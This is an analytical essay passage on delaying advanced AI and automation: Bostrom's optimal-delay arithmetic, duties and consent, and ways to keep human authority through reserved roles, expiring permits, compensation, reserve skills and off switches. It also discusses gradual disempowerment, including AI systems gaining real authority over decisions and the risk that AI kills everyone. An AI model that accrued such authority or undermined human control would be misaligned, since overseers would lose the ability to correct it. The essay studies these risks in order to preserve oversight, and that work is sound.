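The debate over pausing the development of advanced AI involves much larger numbers. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent almost all of them, a year's delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.76 percentage points. That threshold is much easier to assess than one part in four billion, because safety researchers can at least argue about whether another year of work would achieve it.

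Bostrom calculates how long to wait. If the risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate $r$ per year, the best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right),$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and $m_1$ the rate after it, or zero delay if the formula gives a negative number. With safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 10% means launching immediately. At 20% the best wait is about eight months, at 50% about nine years, and at 80% about 14.

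Bostrom sets the annual death rate, $m_0$, at 2.5%, which gives people an average of 40 years left to live. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the population per year. A constant rate ignores how much the risk of dying rises with age. Using 0.76% in the formula raises the best delay for a 10% risk from zero to nearly five years. The death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged, so 0.76% is too low for long delays, but it's more accurate than 2.5% for a delay of a few years. Bostrom's results that favor the shortest delays therefore depend partly on his simplified death rate.

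He prefers to pause late, because researchers can learn much more once they have the finished system to test. He expects rapid progress in the first weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and less after that. He also says the decision should depend on what the tests show.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prompted part of Bostrom's paper, want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. They disagree with Bostrom mostly about the odds of disaster. In his simplest model, launching is a mistake if the risk is above 97%, and they think disaster is almost certain. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, presents the case for a rush as a threat to his own life, and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In Bostrom's models, older people have an interest in launching sooner, but only if the risk is as low as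 the particular model assumes.

Another objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. His 2003 paper showed that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds the best launch date by comparing the risk from AI with the background risk of other catastrophes. Suppose that the background risk is 0.1% a year, that a safe launch would remove it, and that the AI risk again starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should then wait about 22 years, whereas Bostrom's formula gives an immediate launch. Both calculations use the same risks, so the difference comes from whether people not yet born count.

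Bostrom can reply that governments rarely give much weight to people who may live in a thousand years, or even to foreigners alive today, but this doesn't show that governments are right to give them so little weight.

Loss of influence barely affects his result. If superintelligence always left people powerless, and this halved the value of each year, life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to 1,400, and launching it would be worthwhile at any risk of death below 94%. Even if a powerless year were worth only a tenth as much, the limit would be 71%. Readers who find this absurd probably doubt that powerless people would be allowed to live for 1,400 years, or think that being governed without consent is more than a reduction in the quality of life.

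### Duties to particular people

Many moral views reject such sums because they weigh small risks, added up across billions of people, against deaths. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation, strangers will send the money, but few people will mourn the extra deaths if hospitals deteriorate for lack of taxes. Some would call this a bias, like those that favour the drivers who come to City Hall. Others would say people have stronger duties to someone whose need they know about.

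The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a reason for the second view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks a rule is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it, and that people may object only on their own behalf. In his example, a technician at a television station is trapped and receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon says the station must rescue him, however many people are watching, because no viewer has an objection as strong as the technician's.

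On this view, the break-even calculation is mistaken because it compares total lives rather than the risks to each person. If a US policy leads to 10,000 American deaths and makes a global catastrophe less likely by 1.2 in a million, each American faces an extra risk of about 29 in a million in exchange for a reduction of 1.2 in a million in the risk of catastrophe. An American could reasonably reject the policy, even though it is expected to save as many lives worldwide as are lost. The objection is even stronger for a patient whom the delay will probably harm, such as a suicidal man who can't find a therapist and whose state has banned a chatbot that works.

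Victims who are anonymous at first may also become identifiable. A health service that put off AI screening could later run the software on its old mammograms and find some of the women whose cancers the software would have caught. It would have to explain to them why it waited. Wanting better evidence is a good reason, since the evidence was for the benefit of women like them, but wanting radiologists to keep their bargaining power is much harder to defend.

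Stopping someone from helping a patient needs a stronger justification than failing to help her. A hospital that is slow to buy software fails to help its patients, which is bad but common. Illinois stops someone else from helping when it forbids a willing company to treat a willing patient. If the reason is to preserve other people's leverage, the patient can object that the state is using her suffering as a means to their ends.

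Societies ask people to bear risks for the sake of their institutions. Courts release defendants whom prosecutors can't prove guilty, and some of them go on to hurt someone. Most people accept this because anyone could be wrongly accused and because a government that could jail people without proof would be dangerous. The same reasons can support delaying automation to protect judges' independence, but they don't easily support delaying it to protect taxi drivers' jobs, because passengers gain little from the drivers' power.

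### Consent to being governed

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a government may rule people only with their consent, and that nobody can consent to becoming a slave. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. On both views, a government that no longer needs its citizens and that they can't remove wrongs them even if it gives them long and comfortable lives. No value of $w$ captures this objection, because it is about who has the power to decide, however well they decide.

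If citizens may not permanently give up their power to withdraw consent from a government, then automating an army under one person's control is wrong however many lives it would save. But this objection covers only what people need in order to withdraw consent, such as elections, courts and soldiers who won't fire on protesters. Voters don't need human taxi drivers to remove a government. If a city's voters choose robotaxis, they have consented to them and can reverse the decision at the next election.

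The lack of consent also weakens Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery. A patient decides for herself whether to risk the operation, whereas a few companies and governments could launch superintelligence for 8.2 billion people who never agreed to it. Waiting could also be imposed without consent, because those who would die during the delay might have preferred to take the risk. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. No launch date would therefore suit everyone, and no existing institution lets everyone vote on one.

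## Whether the benefits can be had without losing the safeguard

Many of these conflicts would ease if a machine could do the work while people kept the power to direct it and stop it. How much this would save and protect depends on the job. The table compares the six cases, with bail and armed force in separate rows.

| Case and rule | What delay loses | Strength of the evidence | Leverage the role carries | Whether the rule protects it |
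|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis (laws that keep them out of Boston and New York City) | Up to 4 serious crashes a year in a mid-sized city | Strong on Waymo's injury crashes, weak on deaths and other companies | Some, through lobbying | Yes, while the cars stay out |
| A driver in every robotaxi (Minneapolis, vetoed) | About the same, because few companies would pay for one | Good on the cars, rough on the price | Almost none for a monitor | No |
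| Breast scans (two-reader rules) | In England, between no deaths and 350 over three years | Strong that AI finds more cancers, weak that it saves lives | Modest: doctors can refuse to cut corners | Yes, though one reader would do |
| AI therapy and prescribing (Illinois, Utah) | Relief for people without a therapist, and perhaps 40 lives a year in Utah | Fair for supervised chatbots, weak for the rest | Modest, as for radiologists | In clinics only |
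| Port cranes (East and Gulf Coast contract) | A few dollars per person a year at most, and some injuries | Mixed, often from interested parties | High: dockworkers can close a port | Mostly, until 2030 |
| Bail (judges may override scores) | About 24 missed court dates or arrests per 1,000 people released | Strong on prediction, weak on what courts would gain | High: judges can refuse to jail someone | Yes |
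| Armed force (mostly policy, few laws) | Soldiers' lives, some police shootings, an advantage in war | Mostly guesswork | Highest, if enough people refuse | Only partly |

Delaying automation does the most harm to health in driving, screening and treatment, where workers have little power over governments. Dockworkers, judges and soldiers have much more power, and keeping them in their jobs does less measurable harm, except in war, where a state could lose territory if its enemies automate their drones first.

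Few of these rules were meant to give workers leverage. Minneapolis wanted to protect drivers' income and passengers' safety, Illinois wanted to protect patients, and Germany requires two radiologists for accuracy. Only the dockworkers bargained for their own power. Several rules therefore keep more people in the job than the safeguard requires. One radiologist can object to an unsafe recall threshold about as well as two, and 250 guards were enough to threaten two ports. Soldiers are different, because a few who refuse may achieve nothing if the rest obey.

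### Task and authority

According to the separation thesis, a machine can take over a task while people keep the authority to set its aims, refuse it or stop it. Many professions already work this way. An engineer stamps building plans that software helped to draw, and an accountant certifies figures she didn't add up herself. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) distinguishes roles where the law requires a responsible human, such as a judge issuing a ruling, from roles where people merely expect one, such as a teacher leading a class discussion. The legal requirements will probably last longer, because expectations can change once people get used to a machine.

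*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives a test for research teams that also suits clinics and courts. Human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone senior. Otherwise her signature is only a formality, and she may be blamed for results she couldn't control. Showing her the machine's explanation or confidence score hasn't reliably helped.

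The Swedish breast screening trial met these conditions. Radiologists looked at the images themselves, could recall a woman for more tests, and often rejected the software's advice.

Driverless taxis don't need human approval for each turn. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* allows broad delegation of routine, reversible actions and asks for stronger authorisation where mistakes are costly or hard to undo. For a city, the permit is the authorisation that matters. Human drivers never decided where a taxi company could operate or what it recorded, so replacing them doesn't take that power from the public. California's order against Waymo's freeway driving also showed that a regulator can stop the cars.

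Bail is harder, because a judge may have only a few minutes per case. Suppose hearings last 5 minutes, and a court extends them to 15 whenever the score recommends bail or detention, which it did in about 35% of the Wisconsin and Utah cases. The average hearing would then take 8.5 minutes, so the court would need 70% more judge time for bail. It would take less judge time to copy the Swedish trial and have judges write down a provisional decision before they see the score. That would also leave a record of how often judges change their decisions after seeing it.

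So separation can work for all three tasks. But it preserves only the authority that rules give people, not the leverage they have because others need them. A city that licenses robotaxis keeps its power over Waymo, but the drivers who are replaced can no longer strike. The main dispute over the thesis is whether authority can last without leverage.

### A short list of human roles

One way to avoid most of the harm of delay is to reserve only a few decisions for people, such as judging and the use of force, and let machines compete for everything else. There are precedents. Since 2018 European Union law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to face decisions with legal effects made entirely by machines. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

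People who agree that humans should stay in the job can still disagree about what that requires. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds wide support for keeping humans in the chain of decisions that leads to killing, but for different reasons. Some people want a human who can answer for bad outcomes. Others think only humans can apply the laws of war, which were written for humans. A 2012 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and one officer supervising a thousand drones might satisfy that.

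Such an officer could be held responsible for a massacre, but he would be a weak defence against a coup. As with the ten army units considered earlier, the chance that somebody refuses grows with the number of people the plotters need. If each commander independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 10% with one commander and 96% with thirty. A list that protects citizens from their own government should therefore specify how many people must consent, as well as require that a human decide.

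Reserving a short list of jobs for humans would also be cheap. The United States has a little over 2 million active-duty troops, police officers and judges. At $120,000 each in pay and benefits, they cost about $250 billion a year, under 1% of national output. The country could afford to keep them even if machines could do all their work for free. The greater loss would be the soldiers who still died on patrols that machines could have taken over.

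The list includes the refusals that have mattered in the past. It leaves out everyone else's bargaining power, including that of dockworkers, who are the hardest group to classify.

### Permits that expire

For taxis, a permit tied to measured safety would avoid nearly all the crashes that a ban causes. Mayor Frey wanted Minneapolis to both welcome and regulate robotaxis, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares*. A permit could allow both if the regulator can learn quickly enough whether a company's cars are safe.

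If $h$ is the human crash rate per million miles and $m$ the company's, the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing that the company is safer is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{h} + 0.84\sqrt{m}}{h - m}\right)^2$$

million miles. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A company that halves this rate would need about 5 million miles to prove it, and one as good as Waymo about 1.6 million. Each Waymo drives roughly 1,000 miles a week, so a fleet of 100 cars would cover 5 million miles in a year. Serious crashes are much rarer, and proving that a company halves those would take 95 million miles, or 18 years with the same fleet. A one-year permit for 100 cars, renewed and enlarged on the basis of injury crashes, would therefore be practical.

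The regulator would also have to decide which crashes count. In the IIHS study, Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, according to Smart Cities Dive. Counting every crash penalises a company for other people's driving, while counting only the crashes it causes requires someone to assign fault. IIHS also says the national reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion", as Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reported. A city or state could fix this for its own streets by making crash and mileage reports a condition of the permit.

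If a company's permission to run a service has an expiry date, the company has to ask again, and drivers and disabled passengers get another hearing. Otherwise, when politicians do nothing, the service continues unless its opponents find enough votes to stop it. But renewal can become a formality. American television and radio stations must renew their licences every eight years, and the regulator almost never refuses.

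Permits keep the public's authority over the company. They don't replace the drivers' income or their leverage.

### Compensation and ownership

Paying the people who lose their jobs removes the strongest reason for blocking a machine. Dockworkers have accepted such payments since 1960, and a city could fund similar payments by taxing robotaxi rides. Workers could instead receive shares in the companies that replace them, which would also give them a vote on company decisions.

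The shares would have to be large, because replacing an income of $30,000 a year at a 4% return takes $750,000 of capital, or $7.5 billion for 10,000 full-time drivers. Alaska's Permanent Fund is a more modest version. It invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2024 the dividend was $1,702 each, which helps a household but doesn't replace the income from a job.

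Compensation lets the benefits of automation arrive early and keeps one part of the safeguard, because people with money still influence what companies produce even if they no longer have work to withhold. Small payments keep little of this influence, and payments the state can cancel keep it only as long as the state wants.

### Reserve skills

If a service can no longer run without its software, nobody can safely switch that software off. Some organisations therefore work to preserve older skills. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, in case satellite navigation failed. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

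Machines first take over the routine cases, which are the ones people learn from. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who step in only for unusual cases and failures stay accountable but lose the experience they need to handle them. It suggests making experts write down their reasons or imagine in advance how their decision might go wrong. It also suggests that organisations give junior staff suitable tasks for training, because watching an AI work teaches them too little.

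*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is less hopeful about preserving a narrow skill that people always delegate before any other. People are usually right to delegate first to the system that frees up the most attention, so there is no sure remedy. Instead, the paper recommends that people reflect on which of their abilities are fading and cultivate good judgement. That would do little for a radiologist, who needs to spot small tumours.

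Radiologists who screen for breast cancer could keep their skill at reading mammograms without AI, and it would take little extra time. For one mammogram in 20, the software could hide its score until the radiologist had recorded a verdict and then reveal it, so no woman would lose the benefit of the AI. England does 2.1 million screenings a year, so this would cover 105,000 of them. At an extra 30 seconds each, it would take 875 hours, about half of one radiologist's working year.

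Skills kept in reserve prevent the harm a faulty program could do if nobody noticed the fault. They also make human authority real, because a radiologist who can still read scans unaided has grounds for disagreeing with the machine.

### The power to switch a service off

American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. Airlines coped because the plane was a small part of their fleets. Stopping robotaxis would be as manageable today, but much harder in a city with few human drivers left.

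Suppose robotaxis carry a share $s$ of trips, and the remaining drivers can work a fraction $e$ more hours in an emergency. They can cover everyone if

$$s \le \frac{e}{1+e}.$$

If human drivers can work 30% more, robotaxis can carry up to 23% of trips before the city depends on them. A cap at that level would let the city shut them down when needed, but it would give up most of the safety gain. Licensing two or three companies with separately developed software would give up less, since the city could stop one and let the others expand. A single event, such as a power cut, could still stop them all.

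A public off switch lets the public keep its authority over companies, but it doesn't protect against a government that misuses its own power. When dockworkers in Durban refused to unload weapons for Zimbabwe in 2008, the South African government had already approved the shipment. If the port had been automated and the government had held the switch, it would not have stopped the unloading. For an army, the power to stop the machines would have to lie with a body the head of state doesn't control, such as a legislature or a court.

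### Why the authority might not last

People who keep a right but stop exercising it may lose the ability to use it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated governments that hand decisions to very capable AI. In the simulation, human capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards. Procedures for contesting the AI's decisions, combined with guaranteed attention to high-impact issues, delayed this to 25 to 35 years but didn't prevent it, because using the procedures requires the expertise that people are losing.

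Those dates come from equations that Sahoo chose, not from data about any institution, so they show only that the argument is internally consistent. A decade's delay would also be valuable if people used it to build something better. Sahoo proposes keeping some inefficiency on purpose, including protected budgets for long-term problems and some decisions that people must always deliberate over themselves, which is close to reserving a short list of roles for humans.

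People can also lose authority without formally giving it up. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI: a system that chooses which options managers see and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority, even though the managers still sign off on the decisions. Similarly, a bail judge may be free to reject a risk score but have no say over the formula that produces it.

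*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that this power goes to the people who design and configure the system. Human staff resist and reinterpret orders, whereas an AI agent with no ambitions is a "perfect instrument" for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and its data. This is slightly overstated, since AI systems often misread their instructions, but it does point to a gap in the separation thesis. A court that keeps its judges should also control the cut-off for detention, and a screening programme should control its own recall threshold.

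Compensation faces a different objection, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes its profits to support everyone. This solves the economic problem, but citizens now depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depends on their work or taxes and so loses a strong reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues see the same pattern elsewhere. A government that regulates AI-made media to protect the public gains power over what the public hears. Giving voters more direct control over the government makes it more vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion.

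*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, accepts the comparison with oil states and concludes that governments should pass the tax early, while they still need their citizens. It exaggerates when it says that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf monarchies have paid their citizens generously without giving them much say in government, which is a bigger problem for the proposal than poverty would be. A token tax could secure people's income, but it would also let governments rely on AI for revenue, which is the dependence the paper warns about.

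Alaska's dividend shows that a government can cut payments people depend on, and that voters can punish the politician responsible. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. He dropped out of the 2018 election, and the winner had promised larger dividends. This is weak evidence about a fully automated economy, since Alaska still needs its workers, but it suggests that compensation is safest where independent courts and elections are strong.

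Competition makes any list of roles reserved for humans harder to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues observe that if some countries give up AI's benefits to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. That applies much more to a ban on automating most work than to a list that costs under 1% of output. But it does apply to armies, where the side that decides more slowly may lose.

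Small steps can still add up. A city judges each permit on whether one company's cars are safe enough, without considering how many workers across the country have already lost their leverage. It could justify every renewal and still contribute to a nationwide loss of leverage that nobody approved.

### Delegating without losing control

People have always delegated tasks while keeping control of the aims. Shareholders hire managers, patients let surgeons operate, and voters leave most decisions to officials. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that handing decisions to AI could even increase people's control, provided the AI does what they want. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake.

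The notes also dispute the economic argument. Even if wages disappear, people will own the capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earn at more than 50%. People would lose power gradually, so they could study the loss as it happened and respond with better tools than they have now. The notes rate scenarios in which everybody loses power even though AI is obedient as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

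Much of this argument is persuasive about taxis and screening, but it is less reassuring about governments, because it leaves open the possibility that a small group of owners and officials could end up with nearly all the power. For most people, that would be almost as bad as AI having it. Owning capital may not protect them either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost influence to entrepreneurs. Responding later also works only if people still have the means to respond.

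Ordinary delegation works because people can replace those they delegate to. Shareholders can dismiss a manager because other managers want the job and courts enforce the contract. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, delegation isn't disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, replacement options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city with several robotaxi companies and expiring permits meets all three conditions. A country whose president alone commands a robot army has no replacement option and probably no institution able to revise the arrangement.

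Jedlička adds that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalls while the hardest tasks still require people, those people will keep some leverage, and their authority will be easier to maintain. A government can't count on a stall, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the loss of the safeguard as inevitable.

Supporters of separation also argue that resisting automation everywhere wastes political support that people will need to resist it in courts and armies. Kulveit and colleagues' own reasoning favours this view, since they expect more effort to get around limits that sacrifice more value. American Prohibition is a rough parallel, as the national ban on alcohol lasted 13 years, while licensing and age limits remain in force.

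On the other hand, fights over robotaxis may build political support as well as use it up. The unions involved gain members, money and experience, and they might later campaign against automated police. Nobody has tested which effect is larger. But the drivers' campaigns have so far asked for driving jobs, and a coalition formed around those jobs has no obvious reason to defend a judge's independence.

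### Measuring human influence

Better measures could show whether authority decays after machines take over a task. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they propose measuring the complexity of laws and the role of AI in courts and security forces. Fujimoto and Benz note that even within military AI, nobody has a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. They suggest following the same institutions over time to detect it early.

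Several papers from 2026 offer formulas. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) defines an Autonomy Index as

$$AIx = \frac{D + E + R + M}{4},$$

where each part runs from 0 to 1. $D$ is the share of decisions carried out without a human override, $E$ is how far the system acts by itself, $R$ is how far it adapts in real time, and $M$ is how far it can modify itself. A program that jailed people automatically but never adapted would score 0.5, the same as one that scored 0.5 on everything, although the first is far more dangerous to a defendant. The index also can't distinguish a system nobody needs to override from one that nobody can.

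*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. It measures how much cultural material people make, how much of the selection they oversee, how much of their social time they spend with other people, and how varied AI-made culture is compared with human culture. Oversight counts as meaningful only if someone can override the algorithm and the records show overrides above a minimum rate. This is better than counting signatures, but an editor could reach the minimum by rejecting good recommendations at random.

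*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures the effect of an AI adviser on one person:

$$Dis_t = V^{\text{alone}} - \mathbb{E}[V_t].$$

$V^{\text{alone}}$ is how well she could have achieved her original goals without the adviser, and $\mathbb{E}[V_t]$ is how well she can expect to achieve them after relying on it until time $t$. If she could have reached 60 alone and now expects 50, the index is 10. The paper doesn't cover advice that changes her goals, which may be the harder problem for a judge who slowly adopts the priorities built into the score.

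*Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. But chatbot conversations are weak evidence about courts or ports.

None of these measures captures leverage well. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI systems increase a measure of human power based on the range of goals people can reach. The measure doesn't yet include people's ability to influence what others can achieve, such as a dockworker's ability to close a port.

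Hospitals and courts could test the separation thesis more simply by planting errors and measuring how many staff catch, with safeguards so that no patient or defendant comes to harm. Airport security systems already test screeners this way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If staff caught 80% of the errors when the machine arrived and 60% five years later, about 80 planted errors in each period would usually be enough to detect the fall. A steady rate would be good evidence that people can keep their authority after giving up the task.

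Researchers could measure workers' leverage by the share of normal service that continues during a strike. The larger the share, the less the employer needs the workers. When nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981, supervisors and military controllers kept about half the flights going at first and most of them later. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of the strikers. If ports or hospitals published this share after every strike, the public could see workers' leverage shrinking before it was gone.
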